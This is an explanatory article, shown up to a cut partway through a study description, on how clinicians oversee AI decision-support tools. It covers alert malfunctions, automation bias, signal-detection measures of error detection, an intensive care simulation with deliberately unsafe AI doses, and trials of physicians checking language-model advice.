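# Human oversight of AI in clinical decision support: designing tools so that clinicians catch errors

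## Clinical decision support and the clinician as its check

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a prediction or a summary about a particular patient. Older forms are mostly warnings that pop up when a doctor orders a drug, based on rules that people wrote by hand. Newer forms use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from many past cases. They label scans, estimate the risk of future illness and draft consultation notes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, about double the total through 2022, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

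All of these tools make mistakes. The patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked AI in diagnosis among the biggest threats to patient safety in 2026, according to TechTarget (2026). The usual safeguard is human oversight, which means that a person can notice, check and overrule what an AI system produces. In a hospital, that person is normally the doctor, nurse or pharmacist using the tool. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), clinicians who used to produce the diagnosis or draft themselves now review one and decide whether to accept, reject or revise it, which makes them the "final filter". The agency adds that this arrangement assumes people are effective and consistent reviewers, which "does not always hold true".

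### The tools and their errors

A prescribing alert warns clinicians when a drug order may clash with another drug, an allergy or an illness, or when a patient on some drug is due for a test. It can appear when it shouldn't, or fail to appear when it should. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, documented both problems at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert there prompted doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug. It stopped working after the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. A fault in an outside drug classification caused another alert to suggest antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients who already took one.

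Clinical decision support can produce many false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), a study of one large teaching hospital, counted 38,409 alerts for very severe drug interactions between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Many of those overrides were probably sound, since pharmacists made a recommendation for only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Almost half of the alerts concerned a single combination of blood thinners. The rules also did not account for facts about the individual patient, such as the ECG measurement that shows whether certain drugs are risky for them.

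A risk score is a number or flag that estimates how likely a patient is to have, or soon develop, a condition. Many US hospitals use one for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes an elderly woman who arrived at a Nevada emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis flag appeared, and under the hospital's protocol the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. The woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, which might have ended up in her lungs. Even an accurate score can lead to a harmful order. The flag may well have been right about sepsis, but the protocol attached a treatment to it that was wrong for this patient.

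AI image readers mark or label findings on X-rays, scans and mammograms. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) describes a June 2025 report to the FDA that one of them, Sonio Detect, had misidentified fetal body parts during prenatal ultrasound. The report recorded no patient harm, and the software's owner disputes that it indicates a safety problem. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail and cannot establish who or what was at fault.

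Dosing recommenders calculate how much of a drug to give from measurements such as blood sugar. One anonymous reporter told the FDA that insulin software lowered patients' blood sugar twice as fast as at other hospitals. The reporter linked this to several bad outcomes, including a death, but the manufacturer could not confirm the events. In other reports, users caught a calculated insulin overdose before anyone gave it.

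Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a request. In medicine they suggest diagnoses, summarise records and turn recorded conversations into clinical notes. They can make strange errors. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, described a London man in his twenties who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. A tool called Annie generated a summary for his general practice that left out the tonsillitis. It instead listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

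A broken prescribing rule tends to fail the same way for every patient it affects, so someone may eventually notice the pattern. But a language model's mistake may occur only once, in one patient's record, and read as smoothly as the correct text around it.

### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

A wrong output harms a patient only if someone accepts it, or takes the absence of a warning as reassurance, and then turns it into an order, an entry in the record or a decision to do nothing. The result then has to reach a patient whom it can hurt. Some errors are stopped at each step. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of heart tracings that computers had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed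 in 10%.

Four actions by the clinician can break the chain:

- notice that something may be wrong;
- verify, which means comparing the output with evidence that does not come from the system's own say-so, such as the patient, the original scan or a drug reference;
- overrule the output, by correcting it or acting against it;
- escalate, where a private refusal is not enough, to someone with authority over the order or someone who can repair the tool.

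Hart's case had all four. He noticed the catheter, and examining the woman was enough for verification. Overruling the alert was harder, because the charge nurse repeated the instruction on the basis of it and he had to refuse. Escalation depended partly on luck, as a physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's own account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. It illustrates why a bedside clinician might make a good check. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that such models work mostly from the electronic record, which leaves out much that a doctor or nurse can see, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. The argument is weaker for a radiologist, who often has little information beyond the image that the software has already processed.

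Experts can miss an AI's error even when no patient is waiting. A 2024 paper by Google researchers on Med-Gemini, a medical AI model, included one of the model's readings of a head scan, which named a problem in the "basilar ganglia". No such structure exists. The term combines the basal ganglia, a region deep in the brain, with the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. Nobody at Google caught the error, according to a 2025 report from The Verge that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Doctors treat problems in those two places very differently, so a clinician would need to notice a one-syllable difference.

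The best illustration of how verification can fail is an experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. In it, 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one drug that the patient should not have. In a third of the scenarios, the software was faulty and gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong, asked them to double-check against a built-in drug reference that they could open from the alert, and told them to trust the reference if the two disagreed. Students still left out the safe drug in 64% of the faulty scenarios, compared with 7% when the software gave no alerts. Some may never have opened the reference, and others may have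 read it to no effect. Earlier laboratory work had found that some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing".

In the London patient's case, the attempt to overrule the AI failed after the harder work of spotting the error was done. According to the NHS representative whom Nolan quotes, a medical summariser at the practice noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The false diabetes entry stayed in the record, and the patient was invited to diabetic eye screening. The error came to light when a nurse doing a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis and went through the record with the patient. The representative called the episode a "one-off case of human error", while another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable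 if you have an AI system producing completely inaccurate summaries". Both descriptions fit, because a person slipped and the software let a single wrong save undo a correction that was already under way.

Clinicians who catch an error are most likely to skip escalating it, because by then their own patient is safe. When they override an alert, they can often type a reason. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group, some typed complaints that the alert was simply wrong. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reported that five malfunctions were discovered there only because a student researcher reviewing overrides happened to notice the comments. Aaron, McEvoy and Ray (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then examined such comments systematically. The number of comments on an alert did not predict whether its rule was broken, but strongly negative comments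 were associated with faulty advice, and the researchers recommended that hospitals read them routinely.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A commission error is following wrong advice, even when that means not acting. In the prescribing experiment, for example, the commission errors consisted of not prescribing a safe drug.

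The students' omission errors also show why a comparison group matters. They missed the dangerous drug in 78% of scenarios with faulty alerts and in 49% with no alerts. Only the difference of about 29 points is a sign of automation bias. The rest reflects the ordinary difficulty these students had with prescribing, since most rated their own knowledge of medicines as fair. With correct alerts, they missed the drug in 8% of scenarios. Relying on the software helped them a great deal when it worked, which is a good part of why the habit is hard to break.

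Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, especially one that seldom fails. It concerns attention, whereas automation bias shows in the resulting decision. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) says that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks on hand and when their shift is ending. A better tool may therefore make fewer errors but leave clinicians catching a smaller share of those that remain.

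Both ideas came into medicine from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. They were developed mainly in aviation and in process control, where operators monitor automated industrial plant. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both. They found complacency in experts as well as novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. They proposed that attention plays the central part in both. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research from many fields with healthcare in mind. They noted that most studies found decision support improved performance overall,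 but that the new errors it could introduce often went unrecognised.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that omission errors with alerting tools may result from complex reasoning under uncertainty, even though complacency often seems the natural explanation. This reasoning varies with the case, the user's skill and the design of the tool. For example, a radiologist who knows that a program rarely misses a tumour can sensibly treat an unmarked scan as some evidence that the patient is healthy, but this inference will sometimes be wrong. Urging readers to be more careful might help those who are lazy, but it has little to offer those who are already reasoning well from what the screen shows.

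The prescribing experiment gives the sceptics some support. If divided attention fully explained the errors, interruptions should have increased them. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students in some scenarios and gave them longer, more complicated cases in others, but neither significantly affected omission or commission errors. However, the participants were students using a simulated system, and one interruption per case is mild compared with conditions on a hospital ward.

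Language models may make automation bias even more likely, because their fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than its content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this effect as plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

### Checking an output and monitoring a tool

A clinician checking a tool's output judges whether the advice is right for this patient now, while a hospital monitoring the tool assesses how it performs over thousands of patients. The two jobs need different evidence and different people usually do them, so success at one can hide failure at the other.

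No doctor could have spotted the fault in the amiodarone alert from the screen, because the screen looks the same when an alert fails as when the patient doesn't need one. A doctor who remembered the thyroid test unprompted would have protected that patient without learning that the alert was broken. Staff found the first of the Boston malfunctions by chance during a demonstration, and a review of alert firings then found three more, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*. Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the executives who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) set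 out to replace chance discovery with a regular search across a whole health system.

Monitoring of this kind finds faults that no bedside check can, but generally only after the tool has been used in the care of many patients. It would not have helped the man with tonsillitis on the day his summary arrived. Escalation links bedside checks to monitoring by passing the problems users notice to the people who maintain the system. In a collection of 68 alert malfunctions from US healthcare institutions, the malfunctions were most often discovered through user reports, made through the help desk, in a safety report or by calling the system's maintainers directly.

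When regulators and manufacturers name the clinician as a safeguard, they usually mean that the clinician checks each individual output. Annie was registered in the UK as a Class I medical device, the low-risk category. Nolan reports that tools of this kind require a clinician to review each output before anyone acts on it or enters it in the patient's record.

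## What detecting an error means and how it is measured

A clinician who must review every output, under a rule like the one that applies to Annie, can still miss wrong outputs. Two rates measure how well the clinician tells wrong outputs from sound ones. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician rejects, corrects or escalates. The false rejection rate is the share of sound outputs that the clinician rejects.

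Clinicians work as a check only to the extent that they treat wrong outputs differently from sound ones, so a detection rate means little without the rate at which they reject sound outputs. A doctor who rejects everything a dosing tool recommends has a perfect detection rate but has checked nothing. This protects patients from the tool's mistakes but discards everything it got right. A doctor who accepts everything never rejects a sound output, but also catches no errors.

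### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory measures that difference. Psychologists use it for tasks in which someone has to pick out a signal from noise, such as finding a tumour on a scan. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, with the system's error as the signal. They argue that oversight cannot work without reliable error detection, and they divide detection into sensitivity (how well someone can detect errors) and response bias (how readily they report an error, given some evidence of it).

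Suppose that every recommendation leaves the clinician with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but the two overlap, because a sound dose can look odd in an unusual patient and a dangerous dose can look routine. The clinician therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion, above which suspicion leads to rejection. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. Sensitivity is then the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. Its symbol is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

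d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A clinician who rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of sound ones therefore has a d′ of 2. One who rejects 99% of both has a d′ of 0, and so does one who tosses a coin. The criterion has its own formula:

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

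A clinician who readily rejects outputs has a negative c, and one who seldom rejects them has a positive c. When c is zero, the share of wrong outputs the clinician misses equals the share of correct ones he or she rejects.

A poorly placed criterion and a low d′ call for different remedies. Telling staff to be more suspicious may only shift the criterion, so that they catch more errors but also reject more good advice. Raising d′ requires making wrong outputs easier to tell from sound ones, for example by giving staff better information or more knowledge of the condition.

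A high detection rate can come almost entirely from the criterion. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the rest ranged from fake videos to hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted people, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but also 66% of the time if it was right. Those two rates give a d′ of only about 0.4, which means that people were mostly sticking with their first answer whether or not the AI was right.

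### The Imperial College simulation

The most realistic test of whether doctors can stop dangerous AI advice took place in a mock intensive care ward at Imperial College London. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues recruited 38 intensive care physicians, about half of whom had at least five years' experience in the specialty. The ward had a mannequin the physicians could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the bedside nurse.

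Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. After assessing a patient, the physician chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation for both, and the physician could revise the doses and ask for a senior colleague's opinion. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its recommendations, making 152 safe and 76 unsafe. They told the physicians that the tool had done well on past data but had not yet been tested prospectively, on new patients. The first recommendation each physician saw was always safe, to establish some trust.

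At the end of each trial, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if it were about to be given to the patient automatically. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). From these rates,

d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) = 0.95 + 0.55 ≈ 1.5

and c is about −0.2, a slight lean towards rejection. If both rates sat at the less favourable ends of their intervals, d′ would be 1.0, and at the more favourable ends it would be 2.1. This is a figure for the whole group. Each physician saw only two unsafe doses and so could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them, which is far too coarse for a personal d′.

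A d′ of 1.5 is clearly better than guessing, but physicians with that score still have to choose between missing unsafe doses and stopping safe ones. On the same bell curves, they would have to stop about 55% of the safe doses to catch 95% of the unsafe ones. If they stopped only 5% of the safe doses, they would catch about 45% of the unsafe ones.

The study's abstract reports a higher figure, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe recommendations compared with 29% for safe ones. The 92% includes physicians who, instead of stopping the dose, asked for a senior opinion, which the researchers reasonably expected would lead to its rejection, but the 29% counts only stops. If asking for help counts as catching an unsafe dose, asking for help with a safe dose should count as a false alarm. Physicians asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so they stopped or escalated between 36%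 and 65% of them, depending on how often they did both. That puts d′ between 1.0 and 1.8, so including escalation may not improve the result.

Many of those requests also had little to do with the AI, since physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any recommendation. The figure rose to 57% after an unsafe recommendation, so the bad advice prompted some of them to seek help. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%), but the two groups let through similar shares of unsafe doses.

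In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about stopping the dose. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision, but the other two, both juniors, agreed to let the unsafe dose go ahead. Two people are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and a real colleague, like the charge nurse who pressed Adam Hart to start fluids, might be more persuasive than a stranger reading from a script. Physicians gave the answers behind the 83% before the nurse challenged them, so that figure measures what they recognised, not what would have reached the patient.

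The researchers also tracked the physicians' eye movements and got usable recordings from 19 of them. Physicians looked at the AI screen more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one (an average of 960 fixations compared with 700), but they did not look any more at the AI's explanations, the monitor, the chart or the mannequin. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians did not try to work out why the advice might be unsafe. However, the physicians had examined the patient and settled on a dose only minutes earlier, so they could compare the AI's dose with their own without going back to the chart. That comparison counts as verification because their own dose came from examining the patient, but it works only if clinicians make their assessment before they see the recommendation.

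The unsafe doses were also easy to spot. In one scenario, the AI recommended a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose heart valves were infected and leaking. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average gap between the recommended vasopressor dose and the dose the 19 tracked physicians finally prescribed was 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the advice was safe and 0.30 when it was unsafe. The physicians' own first choices typically differed from the group average by about 0.04, so the gap for unsafe advice was about seven times the ordinary disagreement between doctors. The team deliberately chose extreme doses to find a lower bound on how often physicians follow dangerous advice, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the stopping rate. More physicians would presumably have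 missed a dose that was wrong by a factor of two.

### When errors are rare

One in three recommendations in the simulation was unsafe. No hospital would keep a tool with that error rate, so the table shows what the same physicians would do with a better one, applying their rates of 83% and 29% to 1,000 recommendations.

| Share of recommendations that are unsafe | Unsafe, stopped | Unsafe, let through | Sound, stopped | Share of stops that were right |
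|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in three, as in the simulation | 277 | 57 | 193 | 59% |
| 5% | about 42 | 8 or 9 | about 276 | 13% |
| 1% | about 8 | about 2 | about 287 | 3% |

The physicians are equally good at telling unsafe doses from safe ones in every row. But when 5% of doses are unsafe, only about one in eight of their stops is right, and when 1% are unsafe, only about one in 36 is. These physicians would be rejecting sound advice nearly every time they overruled the tool, and they might well conclude that their suspicions were worth little.

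How readily they should reject depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard rule, which applies to anyone checking AI output. A checker should reject an output once it looks more like an error than like a sound output by at least this factor:

β = (share sound ÷ share wrong) × (what is at stake in a sound output ÷ what is at stake in a wrong one)

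The stakes for a sound output are the benefit of accepting it plus the harm of rejecting it. For a wrong output, they are the benefit of rejecting it plus the harm of accepting it. The simulated physicians' rates correspond to a β of about 0.74. If one dose in three is unsafe, that is the best cut-off when a missed unsafe dose matters 2.7 times as much as a needless stop. If 5% of doses are unsafe, a missed one would have to matter about 26 times as much, and if 1% are, about 134 times. Those ratios may be defensible in intensive care, where a needless stop may take a minute of the doctor's time and a missed overdose may kill someone, but they would be hard to defend for a tool that drafts routine letters.

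The table also uses the same detection rate however rare errors are, but people probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other researchers have replicated this "low prevalence effect" many times.

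Low prevalence affects experienced clinicians too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study in which researchers added cases to the normal workload of a 14-radiologist breast screening practice. With these cases included, about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Six of the radiologists also read cases in a laboratory session where cancer was common. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

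Some of this follows from the rule above, because the rarer errors are, the more evidence a checker should require before rejecting. But clinicians don't consciously calculate β while reading scans, and their cut-off may shift too far with experience. These studies looked at missed targets and tumours, and missed AI errors may follow a different pattern. Still, the studies give good reason to treat 83% as optimistic for a tool that is usually right.

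### What the question about stopping measured

Festor and colleagues asked about automatic delivery because physicians can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous, and they explained this difference to participants in the briefing. The answers support the conclusion that intensive care physicians usually recognise a grossly wrong dose as a threat when they have just examined the patient and are then asked about the dose directly.

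The simulation results don't show that physicians would notice the same dose without being asked. On a real ward, nobody asks them whether each recommendation is safe. The physicians in the simulation also had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. The question can't measure omission errors, because when a tool wrongly gives no recommendation, there is nothing to stop.

To answer the question, the physicians also had to imagine a dose that would go ahead unless they intervened, whereas ordinary decision support does nothing until a clinician places an order. A physician who would not have stopped an unsafe dose might still have prescribed something quite different. The 17% of unsafe recommendations that physicians let through is therefore not a rate of dangerous prescriptions. It is closer to the rate at which dangerous doses would get through if a system acted by itself under supervision,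 such as a pump that adjusts its own dose.

Equally, physicians who said they would stop a dose had not necessarily escaped its influence. Across all trials, they changed their own prescription 46% of the time after seeing the AI's. The researchers measured influence as a fraction:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

A physician who starts at 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and ends at 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2. That physician may reject 0.50 as dangerous and still have nearly doubled the dose. Influence scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. On average, vasopressor doses moved further after unsafe advice (0.08 compared with 0.01 after safe advice), probably because the unsafe recommendations were much further from the physicians' initial doses. Fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres an hour compared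 with 80). The physicians whom the unsafe advice moved most tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion, which is somewhat reassuring. But recording only whether physicians would stop the dose would not have revealed the shift.

### Why trust, agreement and override rates are poor substitutes

Few studies of decision support measure detection and false rejection separately. It is easier to ask clinicians whether they trust a tool, or to count how often they follow it. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field's dependence on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, mainly because they miss much of what makes a tool useful or useless to clinicians. The same measures are also poor indicators of whether clinicians catch errors.

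A trust score measures the user's attitude to the tool and doesn't show whether a given output was wrong. Two doctors who both rate a tool at eight out of ten might catch very different shares of its errors. Trust does seem to go along with agreement. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that people with negative attitudes to AI were less likely to agree with its recommendations. But none of the eleven studies in the review that measured attitudes beforehand tested whether those attitudes affected how well people performed.

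When a clinician gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI, the clinician may have adopted the AI's answer or reached it independently, and agreement rates count both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a trial in which some physicians saw an AI's suggested diagnoses during a consultation, while for others the AI ran in the background and its suggestions were hidden. When the AI was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who couldn't. This difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the 57% may just reflect cases that were hard for both the physicians and the AI, but without the second group it could be mistaken for a rate of blind acceptance.

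Override rates have the opposite problem, because clinicians can overrule a tool without catching an error. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 image assessments. They rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 of these, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104. In the 5% row of the table, which uses invented patients, physicians stop about 32% of all recommendations and catch 42 of the 50 unsafe ones. Rejecting 32% at random would give the same override rate but catch about 16. The high override rate for drug interaction alerts likewise doesn't show how often clinicians were right to override them.

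When errors are rare, clinicians who don't check can score higher on accuracy than those who do, even though accuracy looks like the more objective measure. If 1% of recommendations are unsafe, a doctor who accepts everything is right 99% of the time. The Imperial physicians, who wrongly rejected 29% of safe recommendations, would be right only about 71% of the time, although they would catch some unsafe recommendations and the doctor who accepts everything would catch none.

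Accuracy can also stay the same while the kind of error changes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 members of the public judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Task knowledge improved sensitivity but did not protect against this shift. The task was not medical, and the shift concerned people's judgments of the words, not of the AI's reliability. Still, a similar shift in cancer screening would mean more healthy people were called back, and an accuracy score might not show it.

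Sivaraman and colleagues object that clinicians seldom simply accept or reject advice, which is a problem for detection rates as well as reliance measures. Clinicians may follow part of the advice, or a wrong diagnosis may prompt them to order a test that turns out to help. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest keeping reliance measures where they suit the task, but using them in more realistic work. For a dose or a drug order, a yes-or-no measure of detection seems defensible, since the patient either receives the dangerous amount or doesn't, but the drift in the Imperial physicians' doses is a reason to record the final prescription too. For a long clinical summary, detection should probably be measured for each statement, since a doctor might correct two errors and miss a third.

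### Advice that is unusual and better

All of these measures depend on someone knowing which outputs were wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. The same problem arises in medicine when doctors don't know the best treatment. In sepsis, the best doses of fluid and vasopressor for an individual patient remain unknown, and the Imperial physicians' first prescriptions varied widely even when they had identical information.

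Suppose a tool recommends a dose that few intensivists would choose but that is better for the patient than the usual one. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Developers build such tools in the hope of improving on standard care, so some of their best recommendations should look strange. A doctor who stops the dose has made a false rejection if an error means a recommendation that is worse for the patient, but has detected an error if it means one that departs from what a panel of experts would accept.

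The simulation relied on expert opinion. Nagendran and colleagues report that doctors from the research group's own department tried out the cases beforehand and agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The choice of standard hardly matters for extreme doses, since nobody seriously thinks that a massive dose of vasopressor might be an improvement. It matters for more moderate departures from normal practice, where a superior tool would be most likely to show a benefit.

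A good overall d′ can hide a complete inability to tell good advice from bad in such cases. Take the 1,000 recommendations again, with 50 that look alarming, and suppose that ten of the 50 are improvements. Physicians who can't tell these ten from the other 40 will stop 83% of each group. Their overall d′ is still about 1.5, because they easily distinguish alarming doses from ordinary ones. But their d′ among the alarming doses is zero, and they block about eight of the ten improvements. An experiment could detect this by including sound but unusual advice and reporting its false rejection rate separately. The Imperial simulation was not designed to do so, since its safe vasopressor doses were close to what the physicians would have prescribed anyway.

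It isn't clear that a better clinician could avoid many false rejections of unusual doses. Finding out whether an unusual dosing strategy is superior takes many patients, preferably in a trial, and a doctor at one bedside can't observe it. Until that evidence exists, stopping a strange dose or calling a senior colleague is sensible, even when it later counts as a false rejection.

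## How often clinicians catch wrong advice

The intensive care physicians at Imperial College stopped 83% of unsafe doses, which is near the top of what researchers have measured. In other experiments, clinicians caught half of the errors, a third, or as few as 16%. The errors and tasks varied widely, which probably explains more of the gap than differences between the clinicians do.

### Errors in text from a language model

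Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in NEJM AI in April 2026. They recruited 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the usual reference sources and ChatGPT's advice. Half of the physicians got GPT-4o's original advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the advice on three of the cases.

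Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. Under the scoring scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their leading diagnosis and sensible next steps. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports an average score of 84.9% with clean advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the leading diagnosis alone was 90.5% with clean advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Ashoo's *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) quotes the leading-diagnosis figures as the physicians' accuracy, so accounts of the trial can seem to disagree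 when they are reporting different outcomes.

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which neither group received flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three, on both measures. The flawed advice therefore probably lowered scores on those cases by 23 to 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the wrong advice presumably scored even lower.

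The trial doesn't show how often physicians caught wrong advice, because a physician who never opened the advice could still get a flawed case right, and one who spotted the error could still settle on the wrong disease. Both groups had ChatGPT, so it is also unclear whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't support Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference to automation bias. The training may have reduced the bias a good deal and still left a large effect.

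Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring detection because they looked at the replies physicians sent. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a detection rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

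Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. They sent a larger share with the error intact, so some physicians must have edited a draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of checking would have counted those replies as checked. Three-quarters of the participants said they found the drafts safe.

The lowest figure comes from a study of junior clinicians that npj Digital Medicine published in September 2026. According to Ashoo, the clinicians worked through simulated encounters with medical information from GPT-4o and caught 15.8% of its hallucinations, or made-up statements. Thirteen per cent of the clinicians caught none. The group as a whole did no better when more was at stake for the patient.

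A rate that low could mean that the fabrications looked just like true statements, or that the clinicians flagged only what they were sure about. The false rejection rate would distinguish between these explanations. The clinicians' d′ would be about 1.3 if they wrongly flagged 1% of the true statements, not far below the Imperial physicians' 1.5, but about 0.3 if they wrongly flagged 10%. Clinicians should also be readier to reject a statement when missing an error would be more harmful, and these clinicians apparently weren't. Either they kept the same cut-off out of habit, or most of the fabrications aroused no suspicion, so a lower cut-off would have caught few more.

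### Wrong labels that the outcomes contradict

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied an error that becomes visible only over a series of patients, whereas a physician could in principle have caught any of those earlier errors by checking a single case. They asked physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

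The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The physicians still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. That is about ten fewer doses among 30 patients, which would mean about five fewer recoveries with a drug this effective.

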